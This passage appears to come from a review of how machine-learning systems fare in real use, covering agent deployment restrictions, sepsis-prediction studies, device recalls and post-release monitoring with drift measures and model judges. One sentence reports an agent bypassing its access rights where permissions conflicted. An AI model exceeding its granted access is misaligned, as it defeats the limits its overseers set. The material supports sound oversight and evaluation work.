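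They introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing harm later. Cascades tend to begin when people decide what to record and how to collect it, and they are hard to see while they develop. Of the practitioners interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% two or more in a single project.

The ward model could easily have one, because its labels depend partly on which patients went to intensive care. In winter, intensive care is often full, so some very ill patients stay on the ward and eventually recover, and the records mark them as stable. A model with data on how full the hospital is will learn to rate the same readings as less worrying in January than in June. The test set contains the same wrong labels, so the model still scores well. The problem might not show until two years later, when the hospital opens more intensive-care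 beds and the winter alarms still don't sound. The data scientists would then have to relabel five years of records.

The Brazilian team had much the same problem when it spent six months measuring progress against labels it had not checked, though it found out before release. The title of the study by Sambasivan and colleagues, a practitioner's complaint, suggests that nobody looks sooner because building models brings more prestige than checking data. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work often involves several teams, such as database staff and lawyers, which complicates any data project.

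Wrong requirements in conventional projects can cause problems similar to data cascades. If doctors tell a programmer to score pulse but forget that some patients take drugs that slow it, the mistake can also stay hidden for years, though at least it is written down. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed nobody about conventional projects, so their study has no comparable figure to set against its 92%. That figure is also the share of interviewees who had seen at least one cascade, not the share of projects that had one, and someone with a long career has had many chances to see one.

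Part of this is out of date. In 2021 most teams trained their own models on their own data. Many teams that build agents today write instructions for a ready-made language model instead, so they have no training set of their own that could contain errors. They still need good data to test whether the agent works, and often they don't have it.

### How teams get agents into operation

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) gives the fullest account of these newer systems. (Melissa Pan, who co-led the study, is not the Pan who applied reliability engineering to self-driving cars.) Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents were already serving real users, 14 in full operation and six in a pilot. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose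 systems were in operation or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so most of the percentages come from far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team evaluates the agent without a formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
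| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |

The 38% is 11 of the 29 respondents. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%. Pan and colleagues summarise this result as showing that reliability is the main obstacle, but the category also covers speed, computing costs and handling more users, so some of the 11 may have had those in mind. Still, many more people gave this answer than chose compliance and user trust (five) or transparency and governance (one).

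According to the interviews, teams put these agents into operation despite their reliability problems by restricting what the agents can do until their mistakes are tolerable.

The most common restriction on access, used by six teams, was to let the agent read but not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's computer systems, writes a report and proposes a plan, which a human engineer carries out. Three teams let their agents make changes only in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the real one. For example, an agent that updates old code tests its changes there, and they reach the real code only after passing software checks. Another team put a layer of its own code between the agent and the company's tools, so the agent could use only the functions the team chose to expose.

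In 16 of the 20 cases, teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox.

Finally, teams were careful about who used their agents. In the survey, 52% of the agents mainly served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because employees can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. Agents for outside customers often had tighter limits, such as a fixed set of documents to search and a person's approval at critical steps.

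This helps because errors build up over long tasks. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error. If a person checks and corrects the work after every ten steps, fewer errors accumulate. A fixed sequence of steps leaves fewer situations to test. Read-only access limits damage more reliably than instructions to the agent, because ordinary code enforces it. The clinic could apply all of these by having its booking agent propose a list of changes for a receptionist to approve.

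Checking the system's output takes people's time, and a receptionist who has to check every booking may save little. Teams can usually tolerate the delay, though. Of 53 survey respondents, 66% could wait minutes or longer for an answer, because a person doing the same job would take far longer.

Restrictions can also fail. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. A read-only agent can still reveal confidential data, which 69% of the agents in the survey (20 of 29) retrieved. The interviewed teams prioritized output quality over security, and often relied on read-only access and similar limits for security as well.

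### Why so few teams have a benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct results). They relied on experts' opinions, user feedback and A/B tests, in which some users get one version and some another. The interviews suggest that building a benchmark was often impractical. In regulated fields there is little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that tailors its agent to each client would need a new benchmark for each one. The insurance team learns of its agent's mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late.

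Agents are easiest to check in software, because people have already written tests that define what the program should do. Teams can run a coding agent's work against those tests and see within minutes whether it passes.

About half of the 31 respondents used another language model to judge the output. All the interviewed teams that did so combined it with human review. Two of them sent experts the answers that the judge rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of those it rated with high confidence. Without that sample, the experts would not see the judge's high-confidence mistakes.

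Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-AI alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the job. Of those, 83% preferred the agent. This is one of the few comparisons with conventional methods in any of this research, but it measures preference, not safety, and all respondents had already deployed an agent.

### How a newer model can break a working agent

Of the 20 teams, 17 used models that another company owns and updates. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent, and that one team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

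Suppose the clinic's first model often failed to ask whether a patient had transport. The developers added a line in capital letters telling it ALWAYS to confirm transport before moving an appointment. The model still skipped the question sometimes, but mostly when it made no difference. A newer model follows instructions literally, so it refuses to move an appointment for a patient who lives across the road and walks. The code around the agent also checks for the word "CONFIRMED" in capitals, which the old model always wrote. The new one writes "Your appointment is confirmed", so the code treats the booking as failed and tries again.

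The new model is better by most standards, but developers had fitted the instructions, surrounding code and tests to the old one, including its faults. Instructions tend to grow as developers add exceptions and safeguards, and about one in eight of the agents in the survey had instructions of over 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Every line that compensates for one model's weakness may do harm with the next. Sculley and colleagues' slogan, "changing anything changes everything", applies here too, except that the change comes from another company.

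This helps explain why 14 of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Further training often raises scores in research, but written instructions are quicker to fix, and the interviewed teams found that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

Conventional programs also break when a supplier updates a software library, but the supplier can list which functions have changed. No provider could list all the ways a new language model will respond differently, so the team has to run the agent again and check the results, which is much harder for the 15 teams without a benchmark. The study describes this problem but doesn't report how often upgrades cause serious trouble.

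### What the survivors can't tell

The main results cover only agents that reached users, so they cannot show whether restricting an agent improves its chances of getting there. Nearly all the agents that failed may also have been read-only, with fixed workflows and a person approving each step, in which case these restrictions made no difference.

The wider survey includes prototypes, and research prototypes ran for noticeably more steps before a person intervened. That fits with teams tightening the limits before release. It does not show that long runs made any project fail, since a prototype has no users to protect and its developers may not have added the limits yet. The better evidence is that the teams gave reliability as their reason for limiting runs, and that this reason makes sense mathematically. Restriction probably helps, but the study cannot show how much.

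Pan and colleagues acknowledge other biases in their sample. They found interviewees partly through their own contacts and through events for agent developers, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They recommend reading the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed percentages for the industry. The best models at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are well behind today's, so teams may now allow longer runs.

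Pan and colleagues regard the preference for simple, controllable designs as ordinary good engineering, as in conventional software. Agents differ, in their view, because somebody has to keep checking whether an agent's answers are correct after release as well as before. The points program needs monitoring too, but nobody has to check its addition for every patient.

### Are companies dropping the human check?

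*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a more recent survey of 140 people, which VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% said their organisations either let agents make some changes to live code or systems based on automated checks alone, without human approval, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July.

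The 56% includes about 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or tasks, and 24% that were working towards doing so. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The August group had about 118 people, so chance alone could move the 56% by around nine points either way. A 19-point fall is probably too big to be chance if July's sample was similar in size. But VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and they were readers or panel members who chose to take part. The share who make the final decision on buying AI rose from 44% to 53%. Plumb notes that this rise does not explain the fall, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

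The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys. Companies rarely take up new tools that quickly. It seems more likely that the August respondents' companies were rather different from the earlier ones in ways the survey did not measure, which could also explain much of the fall in trust. One month's change is therefore weak evidence that companies are becoming more cautious. The August level is more useful because it suggests that a substantial minority of these organisations had already removed the human check from some low-risk changes.

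In a VentureBeat survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and other language-model features before release said that, in the past year, at least one such feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The figure doesn't show what share of features failed, because a company with one failure among 50 features would give the same answer as a company with two features that both failed. VentureBeat also didn't ask how many conventional programs had passed their tests and then failed in front of customers, and a large company would usually have at least one.

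## Hospital studies: how clinical models performed in use

Hospital records can show how often a model worked and how often it failed, because they cover every patient the model scored and usually what happened to each one. Surveys can count the companies whose AI systems failed, but they rarely show how often those systems worked. The most useful records concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run a program that monitors patients for sepsis, much as the hypothetical ward model monitors them for decline. Researchers have tested one of these programs repeatedly, in two versions and at many hospitals.

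### Epic's first sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a level the hospital has chosen. Like the points program, it adds up weighted inputs, but Epic set the weights by fitting them to data. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient visits. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

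In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 on AUC (AUROC in many medical papers), the same measure used in the X-ray studies, so 0.63 is not far above chance.

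The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Nurses' experience also depends on the alert threshold. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026), a review of sepsis research, reports that at the threshold used in the study, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed about 1,700 of the roughly 2,550 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in about 6,100 stays without it. It flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

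The two sets of figures differ largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers differed on what counted as sepsis, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified septic patients from billing records, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it learns little about the cases they miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not one that matters to hospitals or patients.

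The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. If a patient's score rises only after a doctor has suspected sepsis and started antibiotics, the alarm only reflects what the doctor already suspected. This is a shortcut like those in the X-ray models. The cue is a real sign of sepsis, but it comes too late to help.

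Healthcare IT News reported that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. But raising the threshold would also lower the sensitivity below 33%, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC.

### The same model where sepsis is rarer

About 7% of the stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis. Suppose another hospital installs the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 3.3% of its patients develop sepsis. The formula for positive predictive value then gives:

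| Per 10,000 patients | 7% have sepsis | 3.3% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 330 |
| Correct alarms | 231 | 109 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 1,644 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 6% |

The published figure was 12% because the exact sepsis rate was 6.6%. With the same model, a hospital that expected one in eight alarms to be right would find that only one in sixteen was. Nurses would answer nearly as many alarms but find half as many septic patients.

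### A better model with uneven results

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital group can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had retrained it and were using it for live alerts. The first version ran silently on the same patients.

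The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were about right, although results in use varied more widely. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

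| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The base rate of sepsis also affects what share of alarms are correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity, yet a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The alert levels also differ a great deal. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

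Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. It did worst at the two sites made up entirely of large specialist hospitals, where cases are more complicated and more patients develop sepsis after admission.

The table leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The study excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the share of cases the model caught there would fall from 60% to about 42%. But doctors may not need much help to recognise a patient who arrives already septic.

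The second version also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues list the first version's use of antibiotics as an input among its likely faults. When they counted only the scores the second version gave before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate (a sign of sepsis), its AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The study counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The live alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was also not designed to show whether the model saved lives.

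By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The 60% and the AUCs in the table are calculated per visit, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version per visit and per prediction on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently and without local retraining. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays.

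| | Each patient counts once | Each prediction counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The researchers counted each patient once by taking a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. They also evaluated predictions hour by hour throughout each stay, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour since admission and averaged the results.

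Suppose a patient has false sepsis alarms on Monday and Wednesday, then another alarm on Friday, four hours before sepsis begins. If each patient is scored once, only the hours before sepsis matter, so this patient counts as a success. Scoring every prediction would count the Monday and Wednesday alarms as errors, as would the nurse who answered them.

Counting patients also makes the model look better than it is. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm, while the median stay for those with sepsis was 6.8 days. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUC does not match any decision a clinician faces. A doctor looking at a score cannot know whether a later one will be used to calculate the AUC instead.

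However, 0.62 is not necessarily the true figure. Wong and colleagues also scored each prediction by whether sepsis began within 12 hours, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at their four sites. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which probably helped. They also seem to have pooled predictions from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stays. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so pooling raises the AUC of a model that gives higher scores early on. Even with these higher AUCs, staff at the four sites would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic in the next 12 hours.

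Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the total, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because a correct alert also mutes the hours after it, and those could count as missed warnings even though the nurse had already been warned. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should at least test the model with muting on.

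### Three definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers choose among several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model against three of these definitions. They ran the model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals without showing its predictions to clinicians.

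| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and the model's scores were the same in every row. Two published AUCs could therefore differ by 0.09 only because the studies defined sepsis differently.

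The overall AUC of 0.89 also depends on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of these visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Part of the overall figure therefore comes from separating people who were well enough to go home from those who were not, which doctors can generally do without a model. The X-ray model that told hospitals apart had gained its high score in a similar way.

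Dutta and colleagues looked for drift too, and found none in the five and a half months of the study.

### Would a points score do better?

Hospitals used points scores to detect sepsis long before they had learned models. Azamfirei and colleagues quote AUCs of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.72 for three common scores, and a combined AUC of 0.87 for 98 AI models from 36 studies. They warn that these figures can't be compared fairly because they come from different patients and definitions. Still, the figures don't suggest that conventional software would have given hospitals better predictions.

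The Epic case is better evidence about uncertainty at release. Hospitals started using the first version without knowing how well it would work on their own patients, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them. The first version was a weighted sum, much like a points score, so if Epic had published the weights, a doctor could have seen at once whether antibiotics added to the total. Outsiders couldn't read the model because of commercial secrecy, which can equally hide the rules of a conventional program.

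### A sepsis system that doctors used

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known success. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 82% of the 9,805 that involved sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, compared with typical response rates of 6% to 45% in earlier studies of similar tools.

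Most of the alerts were still false. About 25% of the flagged patients (8,033 of 31,591) had sepsis by the researchers' definition, and clinicians agreed with 38% of the alerts they judged. Doctors will apparently keep responding to alerts even when most are false, as long as enough are correct.

In a study of 6,877 septic patients at the five hospitals, cited by Azamfirei and colleagues, mortality was also lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The gap was 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for other differences between patients (the plausible range was 1.7 to 5.1 points). But the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Henry and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was severely ill or lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis. Such patients may well die more often however quickly anyone responds.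 Researchers can adjust for the severity in the records, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The study also compared only fast and slow responses to TREWS, so it cannot show how many of these patients would have died without it.

Henry and colleagues have a stake in the result, since two of them and the university can earn money from a company that licenses the system. They also compare TREWS's precision of about one in three with 2.4% for a widely used system, evidently Epic's first version. This exaggerates the difference, because the 2.4% counts only alerts within 24 hours of sepsis. Counting once per patient, as for TREWS, gives 12%.

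Nevertheless, the TREWS team took more care over the release than many hospitals do. It left antibiotics out of the inputs and set each hospital's alert threshold from that hospital's past records, aiming to catch 80% of cases. The alerts then ran silently while engineers monitored how many occurred in different patient groups, and the team explained the system to staff and recruited local clinicians to support it. After a pilot with a few users, the team switched the alerts on everywhere and tracked them through weekly emails.

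The alerts were also less intrusive than a pager. An icon appeared in the doctor's list of patients, and clicking on it showed what had triggered the alert. Clinicians who had used the system recently were 22% more likely to respond within three hours. They were less likely to respond if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, just as nurses respond more slowly after repeated alarms.

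All five hospitals took all of these steps, so the study cannot show which ones mattered. Most of the steps would be just as sensible for a points score.

### A model that did as well in use as in its tests

Virtua Health, a group of five hospitals in New Jersey, built its own sepsis model after finding problems with a commercial one. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93% on the test set. In three weeks of live use, the figures were 91% and 94%. The model raised false alarms for 6% of patients without sepsis, compared with 30% for the commercial one.

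The team worked with clinicians to choose the inputs and checked that each one existed in the live record system, which guards against some of the data faults that engineers at Google described. It also trained the model on patients from the same five hospitals that would use it, so there was less distribution shift.

The base rate of sepsis fell from 13% in the test set to 5% among patients in live use (98 of 1,896). Although sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, the positive predictive value fell from 63% in the test to about 45% in use, going by the published figures. That is still far better than any of the results for Epic's models.

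There are several reasons not to compare the test results directly with the live ones. With only 98 septic patients, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The test labels came from diagnosis codes and the live ones from billing categories, much like the billing records that Singh criticised. The inputs included counts of several types of antibiotic, so the model may partly have recognised patients whom doctors were already treating for an infection. Mahyoub and colleagues acknowledge that hourly alerts may have changed how doctors treated patients, which could have inflated the live results. The study is good evidence that a model can move into operation without an obvious drop in performance, but three weeks is too short to show that the performance will last.

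### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can be accurate and still fit badly into a clinic. Diabetes can damage the back of the eye and cause blindness, and Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google built a model to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

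NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that poor lighting in some clinics led to photographs the system could not grade, and that slow internet connections delayed results. Some patients had to return for another appointment, which was a hardship for them.

Declining to grade a dim photograph is probably safer than guessing, but in a clinic it means the patient has to go somewhere else. In a test set, developers just leave ungradable images out or count them separately. The slow connections would have delayed any online program. The lighting problem has more to do with the model, since a system that only stored photographs for a specialist would have accepted the dim ones, and the specialist might have been able to read some of them.

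*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened in a national programme in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep-learning model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and a specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients for further care because of suspected disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. With so few specialists, the number of referrals matters as much as the model's accuracy.

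### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give a rough idea of how often medical AI goes wrong in general, which studies of single products can't show. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, 60 of the 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 had been recalled, a total of 182 times. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by devices that worked slowly or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

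The 182 recalls outnumber the separate faults because the researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so recalling three devices over one fault could count as three recalls. About 6% of the devices had at least one recall.

The researchers noted that the 43% was about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar FDA rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because many AI devices are fairly new. A device authorised in 2023 cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year, so early recalls will make up a larger share of the total even if the devices are no worse. The comparison group also includes many devices with little or no software. A comparison with conventional diagnostic software of the same age would be more useful.

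Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate study of 903 AI devices, found that devices with no information about supporting clinical studies were also more likely to be recalled. Trials may catch faults before release, or careful manufacturers may be more likely both to run trials and to build good devices. The same study estimated that devices with problems from incorrect use were recalled at about three times the rate of others, though the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold one.

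A recall does not show that a patient was harmed or that the learned part of the device was at fault. A scanner with an AI feature could be recalled because of an ordinary bug or a faulty cable. Recalls also miss failures that nobody reports. A hospital that never checks its sepsis alerts against patient outcomes would have nothing to report, even if the model missed two-thirds of the cases.

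## Reviews of monitoring: finding failures after release

Monitoring is any measurement of a system after its release. For conventional software, it mostly means tracking whether the program is running, how fast it answers, how much computing power it uses and how often it reports an error. A learned model can do well on all of these measures and still be wrong, so a hospital can run a failing model for years without knowing. If the ward model gives a patient a risk of 0.1 when it should have given 0.7, it has still returned a valid number in the usual time. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*.

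The points program can also fail silently, as it did when blank oxygen readings became zeros. But while it runs, a second program can recompute every total from the written rules and report any mismatch within seconds. For a payroll program, which only has to follow rules, this kind of check catches most of the failures that matter. The ward model has no written rules to check against, so its engineers have to find out what happened to the patients.

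### Waiting for the right answer

The ward model's ground truth should be available within a day, when the patient has either got worse or not. For other systems, it takes much longer. If an eye-screening model wrongly clears a patient, the clinic may find out years later, when the patient's sight fails. A bank never finds out whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid their loans.

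According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), user complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves to find failures of generative AI in health. A patient whose risk score was too low never sees the score, so can't complain about it.

Engineers watch for indirect signs that a system's accuracy may have changed. They can compare current inputs with those in the training data, or track the outputs. If the share of patients above the alarm level drops from 8% to 3% in a week, the system's accuracy may have changed, but so may the patients' health. Staff behaviour also provides clues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians override the system, how long they take to deal with its output and how many IT problems they report. It also suggests a review every week or month, with an extra one after an incident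 or a software update.

The model's confidence is another possible substitute. If the model is well calibrated, engineers can estimate its error rate from its probabilities before outcomes arrive. But they have to assume it is still well calibrated, which is what they want to check.

### One drift measure, worked through

A common way to compare inputs is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide an input into ranges, called bins, and compare the share of cases in each bin during a reference period, *e*, with the share now, *a*:

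$$\text{PSI} = \sum (a - e) \times \ln\frac{a}{e}$$

A bin contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, because *a* − *e* and ln(*a*/*e*) have the same sign. Suppose 50% of the patients in the ward model's training records were under 70, but only 30% are this winter.

| Age | *e* | *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
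| 70 or over | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The total is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is negligible and one over 0.25 is a major shift, so this one falls in between.

The rule of thumb does not account for the number of cases. If the reference period is long, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of current cases. With ten bins and no real change, that is nearly 0.2 for a day's 50 patients but under 0.03 for a week's 350. Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With a million cases, a test would flag a move from 50% to 50.2%, which would hardly ever matter.

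### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The PSI measures how much the mix of cases has changed, which may not affect accuracy. This winter's shift towards older patients gives a PSI of 0.17 regardless of how accurate the ward model is for each age group. If the model is right about 90% of patients in both groups, it stays 90% accurate however many older patients arrive. If it is right about 95% of younger patients and 85% of older ones, the shift lowers its accuracy from 90% to 88%.

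Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. This is called concept drift. For example, a new strain of flu might make certain patients get worse much more often, although their readings on admission look the same as in other winters. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 300 might get worse instead of 100. The PSI for every input would be zero, and the alarm rate and the model's confidence would be unchanged, so only the outcomes could reveal the problem. In the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, shifts in the inputs were among the most commonly monitored properties, but only two sources monitored concept drift.

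An ordinary bug can produce a similar result. If a software update attached each patient's blood results to the next patient's file, every potassium reading would be in the wrong place, but the hospital would still have the same set of readings, so the PSI for potassium would be zero. Engineers might catch the fault by checking whether a patient's results had jumped implausibly since the day before, but only if somebody had thought to write that check. The bug would harm the points program just as much.

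### Having people check a sample

A more direct method is to have people check some of the outputs, but this is slow when errors are rare. Say the clinic's booking agent changes 200 appointments a day and a receptionist checks 20 of them at random, or 100 in a working week. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the receptionist will find two or more mistakes in about one week in four. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the receptionist will find fewer than two in about two weeks in five, so one week's checks are poor evidence of whether the error rate has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinic would need about nine weeks of checks, during which the agent would make around 180 wrong changes.

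Reviewers can find more errors per hour by concentrating on doubtful cases. Naveed and colleagues suggest prioritising cases where the model is uncertain, where two monitors disagree or where a mistake would be serious. The clinic would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because doubtful cases are not representative of all cases.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should test separately for a change in the data and for a fall in performance, using methods that need few labelled cases. It describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release. The share of tools that are monitored may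 be higher, since a hospital can monitor a product whose maker has no plan, but hospitals usually cannot rely on the maker to do it.

### Having another model check everything

Engineers increasingly use another language model to judge the output of systems that produce text. This model can check every answer, and it doesn't need a single correct answer to compare with. Naveed and colleagues found that this was the main way of assessing the quality of generated text, and the only method any of their sources used to examine a model's written reasoning.

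The judge's mistakes can distort the results considerably. It might, for example, catch 80% of the booking agent's errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct bookings.

| | Agent's error rate | Judge's false-flag rate | Share of bookings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2% | 5% | 6.5% |
| The agent gets worse | 4% | 5% | 8.0% |
| The judge gets worse instead | 2% | 6.5% | 8.0% |

At first, three-quarters of the flagged bookings are fine, for the same reason that most of the ward alarms were false. When the agent's error rate doubles, the share flagged rises by less than a quarter. A small change in the judge, perhaps because its supplier has updated it, has the same effect on the total as doubling the agent's errors.

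The clinic can tell these apart by having people regularly recheck some of the bookings the judge flagged and some it passed. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing judges with human assessments across different models, subjects and periods, and report that there is still only weak evidence on how reliable judges are in operation. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same errors the agent overlooks.

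A judge that catches 80% of errors is still useful, because it finds far more of them than a receptionist who checks one booking in ten. But the clinic can't treat the share of bookings the judge flags as the agent's error rate.

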